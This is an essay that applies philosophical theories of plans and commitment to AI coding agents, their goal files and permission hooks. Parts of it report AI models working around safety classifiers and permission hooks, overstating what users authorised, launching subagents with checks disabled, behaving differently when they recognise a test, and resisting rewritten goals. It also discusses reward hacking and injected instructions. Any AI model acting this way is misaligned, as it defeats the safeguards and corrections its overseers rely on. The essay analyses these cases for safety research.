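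Bratman argued that if she abandons her plan at setting 25, she can expect to continue to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before then, because the last setting is plainly unacceptable. They grant that some people may be able to stop only at a setting they have planned. Those people should keep to their plans because of their own psychology, not because rationality requires it of everyone.

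Their own account relies on vague projects, such as writing a book. No single hour of work is necessary to finish the book, and at many moments the writer would rather read the newspaper. If she always did what she preferred at the moment, she would never finish. The project therefore requires her to do enough work over the whole period, and permits her at many moments to work even though something else would be better just then. The self-torturer's project of living without much pain likewise permits her to stop at many settings and requires her to stop at one of them in time. If she doesn't, her series of choices is irrational as a whole, even though no single choice is.

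This explains why memory and expectations matter. A wearer who forgot all earlier steps and expected no further offers would be reasonable to accept each one, even if he ended up in agony. An ordinary wearer knows that the offers form a series, so she can judge the series as a whole.

White (2017) considers both this account and the plan-based one incomplete. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't say which setting to stop at, and don't think a theory of rationality has to. They point out that people who browse the web before writing an urgent memo usually stop with enough time left. But a permission that can always be used later is little help to those who don't stop, whereas a plan gives them a definite stopping point.

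The account also doesn't settle the potter's problem, because her project isn't vague. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast vague projects with buying milk on a route that passes seven shops, where someone who has walked past the first six must stop at the seventh. The potter is in the same position in week 10. If she still aims to get €1,000, she has to wait, but she may ask why she can't give up that aim. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum goes further, arguing that any special rational requirements on intentions about the future are either spurious or follow from the ordinary requirement to take the means to one's ends.

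### Whether rationality makes demands across time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden rejects the assumption that rationality applies to a person's life over time. He argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves does not differ importantly from the relation between two people. On this view, having made a plan earlier gives the potter no more reason to follow it in week 10 than she has to follow her neighbour's plan.

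A case adapted from Parfit illustrates Hedden's view. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a committed leftist and knows that at 60 he will be equally committed to the right. He can sign a contract now to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. Each gift looks worthwhile to the self who makes it, whatever the other does. But the two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither gift than both. If two people with opposing politics wasted their money this way, nobody would call the pair irrational. Hedden's view treats the nobleman's two selves like those two people, so the outcome is unfortunate but neither self has necessarily made a mistake.

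The comparison is less convincing for the potter than for the nobleman, because he has changed his deepest values, while she has the same bowls, business and long-term aims in week 10 as today. People also commonly criticise one another for patterns of behaviour, such as making and dropping resolutions every week, without blaming any one decision. Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, takes a middle position. She thinks rationality favours earlier intentions only where this is necessary to avoid self-defeating behaviour. On this view, the potter could switch between two equally good ways of reaching the same result, as long as switching did not leave her worse off.

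DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* draws on Hedden to distinguish intentions from commitments. People who only intend to do something can still decide otherwise, so they may be counting on benefits that only a commitment would bring. In the gallery example, the resolute potter's €1,000 depends on a decision she has yet to make in week 10.

Precommitment works whichever side of this dispute is right. Once the potter has signed the form, she can no longer take the early €600, so she will get €900 whether or not she later has any reason to respect the plan.

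## How a scaffold compares with a commitment device

A line in a goal file and a gate in program code can both keep an agent on its plan, just as either resolve or the signed form could have got the potter past week 10. Verbeek (2007) draws a similar distinction in *Rational Self-Commitment* between causal commitments, which change what a person will be able to do later, and rational commitments, which leave every option open but give the person a reason not to take some of them. In Verbeek's example, Ulysses is walking home to dinner past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. Taking another street would be a causal commitment, while deciding to wave and walk on would be a rational one, since he could still go in but would have a reason not to.

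Verbeek wrote about people, so applying the distinction to scaffolds is an analogy. The documentation for real scaffolds supports the technical part of the analogy, which is that some designs leave an option open and others remove it.

### From advice to enforcement

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) describes seven ways to instruct the company's coding agent. The model follows a prohibition in the project file "most of the time", but can break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains a malicious instruction. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends permissions or hooks. Hooks are handlers that the scaffold runs at set events, and they can block a tool call. An administrator can also install settings that users can't override with their own configuration.

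A project file changes how likely the model is to take each action, while a blocking hook changes which actions the program will carry out. Several designs lie between the two. In the table's example, the plan is to use library X (a package of ready-made code), but the model tends to use library Y.

| Design | Can the agent still use Y? | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Project file, read once | Yes | A resolution |
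| Project file, re-injected | Yes, but the plan is always in recent text | A resolution, with a friend who repeats it |
| Check after the work | Yes, but it may have to redo the work | An inspection |
| Hook in which a model judges each case | Sometimes | A crew that may decide to untie Ulysses |
| Hook with a fixed rule | No | Ulysses' ropes |

*Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), lists four ways people bind themselves: removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, and keeping themselves from knowing that the options exist. A scaffold can remove an option with a hook, delay one by waiting for the user's approval, and withhold information, as when a planner never receives the executor's history.

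Penalizing an option or making it harder to choose affects a language model differently than a person. A fine deters a person because she would rather keep the money, but a model loses nothing when a project runs three hours late, so a warning about the delay is only more advice. Requiring a written justification before switching adds a step, but a model can produce one in seconds.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) gives a formal account of designs that tolerate some departures. It separates hard constraints from soft ones and defines a contract by three numbers: it holds with probability at least *p*, deviations stay within a tolerance δ, and the agent recovers within *k* steps. If behaviour drifts at a natural rate α and the contract corrects it at a faster rate γ, the expected drift is at most

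*D\** = α/γ

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.2. It limits how far the agent is from its plan at a given time, but not the resources the agent uses to leave the plan and return to it, which can be the larger problem.

### One library choice over four sessions

Suppose the project file for the potter's shop specifies library X, and the first pages already use it. In the next four sessions, the model's context inclines it towards Y, X, Y and X in turn, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed. Converting the shop from one library to the other takes three hours.

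With no file, the agent follows its context each time. It switches four times, loses 12 hours and ends with X, where it began.

With the file, suppose the agent ignores it one time in five when the context favours Y. The next context favours X and brings the agent back, so each departure leads to two conversions. If *n* is the number of sessions that favour Y, *q* the chance of ignoring the file, *s* the share of departures that a gate stops and *c* the time for one conversion, the expected loss is

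*n* · *q* · (1 − *s*) · 2*c*

Without a gate, this is 2 × 0.2 × 1 × 6 = 2.4 hours. A gate that stops nine in ten departures reduces it to 0.24 hours. The file therefore saves 9.6 hours, and the gate saves about two more. The numbers are invented, but the file is likely to save more than the gate wherever a model usually follows its project file. If the model ignored the file four times in five, the file would save only 2.4 hours and the gate another 8.64.

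### What a rule for reopening the choice is worth

After the fourth session, a new version of Y comes out that would save ten hours over the rest of the project. Switching takes three hours, so the agent should switch and save a net seven. The next table assumes that the new version also leads the agent to favour Y in the fifth context, and that the agent departs from its file one time in five whether its reason is good or bad.

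| Design | Hours lost in four sessions | Expected gain from the new version | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| File | 2.4 | 1.4 | −1 |
| File and gate | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.1 |
| Complete block on Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File, gate and a rule for reopening | 0.24 | 7 | +6.76 |

The rule is worth nearly seven hours here, more than three times as much as the gate was. This result depends heavily on the assumption about good and bad reasons. If the model always recognised good evidence and set the file aside for it, the file alone would come out 4.6 hours ahead. Adding the gate without the rule would reduce that lead to 0.46 hours, because the gate would also block nine in ten of the sensible switches. An advisory file is therefore better for a model with good judgement, unless the gate can let through switches made for good reasons.

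The rule must also distinguish new evidence from a change of context. In Verbeek's account, which builds on Bratman's, a person reconsiders a plan only after learning something new. If Y merely looks more attractive in a later session, nothing new has been learned. The rule could therefore require something that a program or the potter can check, such as a measured saving of more than three hours. If a better version of Y turns up in one project in ten, the rule saves about 0.7 hours per project. A mistaken reopening can lose six hours, and it could happen in either of two sessions per project. To save time overall, the rule must therefore reopen the plan by mistake in fewer than about 6% of those sessions.

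*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way of storing intentions that could support such a rule. A controller outside the model keeps each pending intention whether or not anyone mentions it again. The objective stays fixed, but the controller can add references to new observations. If the choice of X were stored like this, the agent could collect evidence for Y during its sessions without overwriting the choice.

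### Commitments that someone else made

The potter or an earlier model call usually writes an agent's project file, whereas Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) came to doubt a similar comparison of constitutions to self-binding. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and noted that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. A file from the potter is therefore more like an employer's instruction than a personal resolution.

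A commitment device raises the question of how much weight the later self's wishes deserve. In week 10, the potter would enjoy having the €600 early, which is a reason to let her have it. The question is easier with a scaffold, because no session benefits from converting the shop to Y and back. The potter pays for the hours, and she has no rival self's wishes to weigh against her own.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. An agent may likewise receive messages from several people who want to change its task. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. The agent promised a team member to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final, and someone then cancelled the request. The researchers counted the cancellation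 as valid only if it came from the person who had received the promise, someone that person had named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy.

Without a written policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise when a colleague directly told it to in 89% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Qwen3.5-9B instead carried out the task in 69% of runs after the requester had cancelled it, and transcripts show it first agreeing not to. A rule that only the person promised, or someone that person names, can release the agent made the larger models wrongly drop promises less often, but hardly changed how often the smaller models carried out cancelled ones. Telling the agent whom it had promised made three of the four models compared more likely to carry out cancelled promises, while a record of whether the promise was still in force reduced that mistake.

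When agents kept their own ledger of promises, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled ones. Adding a ledger to a written policy raised the accuracy of gpt-6-luna from 49% to 83%. A line such as "use library X" doesn't record who chose X or who may reverse the choice, and the agent would need to know both to handle a supplier's email recommending Y.

### Resolutions that the agent can't remember making

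Unlike Ulysses, who remembers at the mast that he ordered his crew to tie him there and why, a model in a new session has only the text it is given. A resolution the model makes in one session therefore has no effect on later ones unless the scaffold stores it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses its title phrase for promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remember next time" from an agent without a memory.

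A commitment may still bind someone who has forgotten making it. Verbeek discusses Govert den Hartogh's view that an earlier decision has authority like a doctor's. A patient follows a doctor's orders because the doctor is better placed to judge, and can do so without having taken part in the diagnosis. Verbeek thinks decisions can also create other kinds of reasons, but accepts this account for cases like Ulysses'. The earlier decision loses its authority when the person later has reason to think their current judgement is at least as good.

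For an agent, this condition may or may not hold. The call that chose X may have compared the libraries with a short, clean context, while the session that favours Y has spent forty steps on an unrelated repair. But later sessions also have more information about the code. Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" and expects to change his mind. Mark has no reason to distrust his later judgement, so he shouldn't bind himself. A first session that has written no code is sometimes in the same position. It can record why it chose X so that later sessions can check whether the reasons still apply.

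### Files the agent can edit

An agent that can rewrite the project file can undo its own commitment. Suppose the agent updates the file whenever it switches libraries, and still ignores the file one time in five when the context opposes it. After a switch to Y, the updated file makes the agent more likely to stay with Y, so it switches back less often, and the expected loss over the four sessions falls from 2.4 hours to 1.4. But there is now a 26% chance that the project ends with Y, which the potter never chose and which at that point was no better than X.

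An editable file can therefore make an agent's choices more consistent with one another but less faithful to the user. John Broome's account of decisions has a similar gap. As Verbeek presents it, someone who has decided to go home must either go home or repudiate the decision. Verbeek objects that this requirement does not make the decision any harder to reconsider. An agent that edits the file and then installs Y has fully met Broome's requirement.

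Enforcement has the same weakness if the agent can write to the folder that holds the hook's settings. A gate that the agent can't change literally removes the other options, as Scott Shapiro thinks a genuine decision does. Verbeek rejects Shapiro's theory for people, because people do break genuine decisions and because, if the theory were right, merely deciding would cure weakness of will.

### Options the author didn't foresee

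The potter's decision tree in the gallery example listed everything she could do, but a project file covers only what its author thought of. Suppose a third library, Z, appears, and the potter has made no decision about it. A hook that blocks Y lets the agent convert the shop to Z, while a hook that allows only X blocks Z even if it is much better.

Advice has an advantage over a fixed rule because it can include a reason that a model can apply to new cases. If the file reads "use X, because its licence lets us sell the shop's design later", a model can use that reason to decide whether Z is suitable. A hook that calls a model could do the same, and Anthropic's guide to hooks recommends this kind of hook for decisions that need judgement. The scaffold then guarantees that the check runs, but not that its answer is right.

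### Whether the model or the whole system is coherent

If Y is completely blocked, the agent uses X in every session. It is debatable whether this makes the model itself coherent or only the system of model, file and hook, and the question resembles an older dispute about markets. Clark (1996), in *Economic Reason*, argues that human reasoning works under time pressure and depends closely on external structures. Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2019), in *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions*, explain how Clark applied this to markets, where rules and incentives can affect the outcome more than the traders' own thinking does. Economists have shown that a market can be efficient even with simulated "zero-intelligence" traders.

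The purchasing experiment by Zhang and colleagues includes a hypothetical agent much like those traders. It attempts every requested step and nearly always succeeds, because a program blocks the forbidden ones. Credit for that result belongs to the system as a whole. The same argument extends to advisory files if one accepts Clark's parity principle, which treats an outside process as part of thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened in the head. For example, a note recording which library was chosen does the job of a memory.

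Vallier (2015), in *Is Economic Rationality in the Head?*, defends the opposite view of markets, that institutions reduce the effort of thinking and deciding but the rationality belongs to the individuals they help. The experiments on plan adherence fit this view better, since models given the same written plan followed it to very different degrees. Devstral-small mostly followed the plan even when it was absent. Vallier also considers the argument that we should count the surroundings as part of the mind because they keep its preferences stable. He replies that we would first need an account of what the agent wants. A file that always names the same goal doesn't by itself show that anything wants that goal.

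Gallagher and colleagues think Clark's account is too one-sided, because people also create the markets that constrain them. Agents that write their own plans are similarly constrained by something they created, which makes it harder to attribute their coherence to one part of the system.

In practice, whether to consider the model or the whole system can depend on the prediction one needs. The whole system is the right unit for predicting which library the shop will use next month, but predicting what happens when the file is missing or contains nothing about Z requires knowing the model. With a strict gate, the coherence in the library choice belongs almost entirely to the system. With an advisory file, it depends on both the file and the model, because the agent would alternate between libraries if the file were missing or the model ignored it.

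### What an outside observer could detect

Someone who sees only the finished code can't easily distinguish these cases. Over two sessions that favour Y, an agent with only a file has a 64% chance of never switching, and an agent that also has the gate has a 96% chance, so the absence of a switch is weak evidence for either. Over 20 such sessions, the chances fall to about 1% and 67%. Never switching would then be strong evidence against the file working alone, but the model might still have preferred X all along.

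Andreou notes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that people, too, may choose out of habit or by following a plan without thinking, rather than from preference. To show that an agent was resolute, an observer would need evidence that the model favoured Y but used X anyway. Replaying the same context without the file would show what the model does without it. Even if it then chose Y, the file might have worked by making X look better, so that the model no longer had a preference for Y to resist.

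Access to the model's reasoning helps a little more. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) repeatedly interrupted models' reasoning to test which action they would choose if they had to answer at once. The preferred action changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated its choice, the preference had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. An observer could use this method to see whether a model leans towards Y before it settles on X, which a written statement such as "I will keep to X" would come too late to show.

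Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether it examines behaviour or internal states. One of their reasons is that observers can always describe a goal in more detail. "Use X" and "use X unless switching saves more than three hours" predict the same behaviour until the new version of Y comes out. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. An observer can still distinguish between particular explanations by changing one part at a time. If the potter changes the file to Y and the agent follows, the file affects the agent's choice. If the agent's log contains blocked attempts to install Y, the gate has been stopping the agent from switching, which the finished code doesn't show.

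## Whether the written goal is the system's goal

The potter can read her agent's goal file to see what it is supposed to do. If the file also shows what the agent is actually trying to do, she can check or change that goal by reading or editing the file. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that agents like this do have readable, editable goals, which makes them much safer than other kinds of AI.

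### Goals as sentences in a program

The two philosophers describe a language agent as a language model with files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program around the model gives each sentence its role. For example, a sentence acts as a desire if the program includes it in every prompt for a plan. The argument requires only that the agent behave as though it wants things, not that it want them in the full sense.

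Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are agents built on GPT-3.5. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program records what the resident observes, has the model score each observation for importance, and gives the important ones back to the model when it plans the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the others for their votes. That goal was written in his files, so anyone could have read there why he was campaigning.

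Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast such agents with systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards an AI for certain results and adjusts its network so that it earns more reward. The designer has to express the goal as a formula, which often fails to capture what the designer wants. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. A designer can tell a language agent in words to put the red brick on the blue one, and the agent's model distinguishes stacking a brick from turning it over.

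A correct reward can also teach the wrong goal. Another AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting that had many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as well as chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predict that a language agent told to open chests would collect only as many keys as it needed, because its model has learned what keys are for.

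Supporters of language-model cognitive architectures make a related argument. A cognitive architecture is a computational model of how mental abilities, such as memory and planning, work together. In these designs, a language model does the reasoning, and a program adds memory, tools and checks on progress. The builder can write ethical goals next to the task, have a separate model call review each plan before the agent acts, and repeat the goals often enough to keep them in the model's context. Supporters add that companies already want such agents because they are useful, so this kind of safety wouldn't require giving up a more profitable design. But the argument leaves open whether an agent will keep interpreting its goals the same way as it gains experience.

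### From 10% to 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify their argument, starting from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with catastrophic results for humanity. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of four steps, each calculated on the assumption that AGI exists and the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Milder reductions |
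|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The first two numbers fall because a goal written in plain language is easier to get right. The third falls because people, or simpler AI systems, could read an agent's plans and stop it. With the large reductions, the estimated risk is 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. With the milder ones, it is about five times lower. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present both results as illustrations, and summarise their view as about a tenfold reduction.

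The reduced figures are also meant to allow for the chance that developers build some other kind of AGI, which makes 0.05% very hard to defend. If other kinds keep Carlsmith's 10% risk, an overall risk of 0.05% requires at least a 99.5% chance that AGI will be a language agent, even if language agents are perfectly safe. An overall risk of 1.9% requires at least an 81% chance.

### Whether the program or the model gives a sentence its role

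According to the paper, the agent's architecture enforces the roles of its stored sentences. One objection is that a program can give a sentence a role that doesn't match its words. If someone altered BabyAGI to store the opposite of every task and reverse it before use, the queue would contain "Do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one.

This example does little to weaken Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, which requires only that people can work out from the agent's design how to translate its stored words, even if those words don't carry their ordinary meaning. A person who reads the altered program can see that it reverses each task, and can translate the queue accordingly.

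However, much of the translation in a real agent happens inside the model, where nobody can read the rule. The program guarantees that the goal *g* appears in the prompt, but it doesn't determine how the model's next action depends on *g*. The potter's file contains the line "Card payments, no accounts". One model may take this to mean that buyers don't have to open an account. Another may take it to mean that the shop should have no logins at all, which would lock the potter out of her own order list.

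Stronger models make fewer such mistakes but still make some. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A goal file would have contained the right words in each case, despite the model's mistakes.

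Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about keys almost directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

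In a third setting, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

When the task was easy, the agent rarely moved towards the key by mistake. With no door, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were correct. A larger model might ignore the key altogether, but the result still counts against the claim that a model's knowledge of keys protects it from this error. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The general knowledge that lets a model understand "stack the bricks" can therefore also give it aims that nobody wrote down.

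### Models trained to be agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether the model inside an agent could have goals of its own. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly served another purpose. They think this is unlikely because the model receives no indication that its output controls an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know which answers would steer the agent towards its own goals. And since its weights don't change during the run, it could pursue a long-term plan only by writing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

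The premise that the model doesn't know was already doubtful in 2023, because AutoGPT, one of the paper's examples, prompted its model to choose the next command. By 2026 the premise was false for leading models, because developers train them to work as agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes reviews of the environments in which the model learned to operate a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of that model as an agent in Claude Code.

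Mythos 5.1 has also acted on information about its scaffold. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started subagents with their permission checks turned off. To do this, a model needs some grasp that its output starts other agents and that a check would otherwise apply to them.

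Some models also take account of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The models were right that the audit was a test. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed what the model did, so it is hard to know how far good behaviour in the audit would carry over to ordinary work.

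The argument about memory also has a gap, because a model doesn't need to store a secret plan if it would arrive at the same plan whenever it received a similar prompt. The model could work out the secret plan again on each call, and the files would then contain only the plan for the party. Similarly, separate sessions of a coding agent may all choose the same library without a note specifying it.

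None of this shows that current models have secret goals. Anthropic judged that the workarounds, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, were attempts to finish the user's task. It found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that the design of a language agent makes hidden goals nearly impossible, whereas Anthropic looked for signs of them and found none. The strength of Anthropic's evidence depends on how well its monitoring works, and the same document reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

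Training models as agents also weakens the contrast with reinforcement learning. An agent that follows a sentence in a file may run on a model that learned to act from a reward formula. That model carries the same risk of learning the wrong thing as the AI that turned over the Lego brick. Anthropic's review of the training data for Mythos 5.1 has a section on reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing what the designer intended. If plain-language goals made AGI no easier to align, the first two numbers in the table would return to 0.40 and 0.65. The risk would then be about 1% with the large reduction in the third number and 4.9% with the milder one.

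Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest safeguards that don't depend on the model's ignorance. An older model could grade each plan for danger, or the agent could act only if ten copies of the model recommended the same plan. Requiring agreement works best against random errors, since ten copies that all misread "no accounts" in the same way would agree on the wrong checkout.

They also discussed evidence that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning to support an answer the user had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. They weren't greatly worried, partly because GPT-4 didn't do this when they tried it and partly because they didn't expect language agents' prompts to contain such hints. But an agent's prompt contains emails, web pages and its own earlier actions, and in the trading experiments such material turned some models away from their goal.

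### Looking for the goal inside the model

Another way to check a stored goal is to compare it with what the model represents internally. Arghal and colleagues did this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations. They recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before and just after it reasoned about a move, and trained probes to identify what was in each square of the grid.

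The probes recovered an approximate map of the grid, identifying about 75% of squares correctly before the model reasoned. They rarely missed the goal square but often marked its neighbours as goals too. Their best guess for its position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since the agent has only four moves to choose from.

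The team also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from activations at three tokens. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the agent's reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from after it. Its best result for five moves in a row was 7.3%, using activations from before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The agent therefore held some information about its route before it wrote anything. During reasoning, the next move became easier to decode, while the map and the later moves became harder.

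These probes can't yet replace a goal file. They show that the model has information about where the goal square is, which it would need whether it was trying to reach the square or avoid it. Developers also know what to look for on a grid, but no one has a list of the possible aims of an agent that builds a web shop. And reading a representation didn't give the researchers control over it. When they replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere, the model's choice of move changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once.

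### When the text comes after the decision

A plan in plain language is most useful to an overseer if the agent writes it before deciding. But *The belief-action gap in language model agents* interrupted GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, this time on a grid with a key and a locked door, and found that the model's preference usually settled before the text stated a choice. On average, the model gave the move it eventually made a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

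The rise was almost the same when the researchers counted only interruptions before the text mentioned any move as a decision. An overseer reading the reasoning as the model wrote it would usually learn of the decision late.

The model's statements about its situation didn't always match its moves either. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. Its preference also changed from a good move to a worse one on 161 occasions. In 66 of them, it answered all six questions about the current state of the grid correctly both before and after the change.

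The text still strongly affected the choice. The researchers took a prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, the researchers added one sentence endorsing the model's second choice. The model switched every time if its probability for the eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

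Editing the activations was much less effective. The best edit replaced the complete internal state at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning and produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that people can both read and set a language agent's goals. This experiment supports the claim about setting them more than the one about reading them, because text influences the model's actions more reliably than it reveals them. However, the researchers edited reasoning about one move, whereas a sentence in a goal file is part of a much longer context that also influences the model. The influence of a single sentence also makes the agent vulnerable, because an email or a web page can supply one as easily as the potter can.

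The third number in the table depends on people reading the files, since they have to detect a dangerous plan before they can stop it. If reading them didn't help, that number would return to 0.40, and the risk would be 0.5% with the large reductions in the first two numbers and 3.7% with the milder ones. The truth is probably between no help and the help the table assumes, because an agent that writes long plans in ordinary language gives an overseer at least some chance of noticing a bad one.

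### Steady pursuit of a bad goal

Whether an agent should hold firmly to its written goal depends on how good the goal is. Suppose a session is worth 1 if the agent works on the right goal and does damage *L* if it works on a wrong one. If *s* is the share of sessions in which it follows its file, and *e* is the chance that the file is wrong, the expected value of a session is

*s* · (1 − *e* · (1 + *L*))

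This assumes that a session spent on anything else is worth nothing. Greater steadiness raises *s*, which multiplies the harm as well as the benefit, so it helps only if *e* is below 1/(1 + *L*). In the potter's shop, where a wrong session might do damage of *L* = 3, steadiness helps if the file is wrong less than a quarter of the time. For an agent that can move large sums of money, with *L* = 99, the limit is 1%.

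A readable file helps keep *e* low because the potter or a program can catch a wrong entry before the agent acts on it, which isn't possible when the goal is stored only in a network's weights.

Reading the goal file can't reveal a problem that its author didn't foresee. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that mines the seabed without human contact and discovers an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They accept a real danger that the agent would keep mining, though they think a person might do the same. The goal in its file would still be exactly what its owners wrote, and an agent that drifted easily from that goal would do less damage.

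The incidents with Mythos 5.1 are a milder version of this. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to complete the user's task when it worked around the permission hooks. An overseer who compared its goal with the user's request would have found no difference. A scaffold that pushes an agent to finish, for instance by restarting it whenever it tries to stop, could make such workarounds more likely unless it enforces limits just as firmly. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, so persistence and respect for limits can improve together.

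An agent that holds to its goal can also be harder to correct. In the goal-reversal test, two models kept maximising profits after researchers had rewritten the goal in their system prompt. The potter would see the new goal in the file and might assume that the agent had adopted it. The risk is greater if she has told the agent never to let its goals change, in order to prevent drift, because it could then resist her own correction.

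An agent can, in principle, ignore a stray email about its goal and still accept a change from its owner, provided its records specify who may change the goal. Stopping the agent needn't depend on the model's judgement. The Codex program starts no new round of work after the user pauses a goal, however the model interprets the text. This protection depends on the code working correctly, and such code can fail, as did the permission hooks that Mythos 5.1 worked around.
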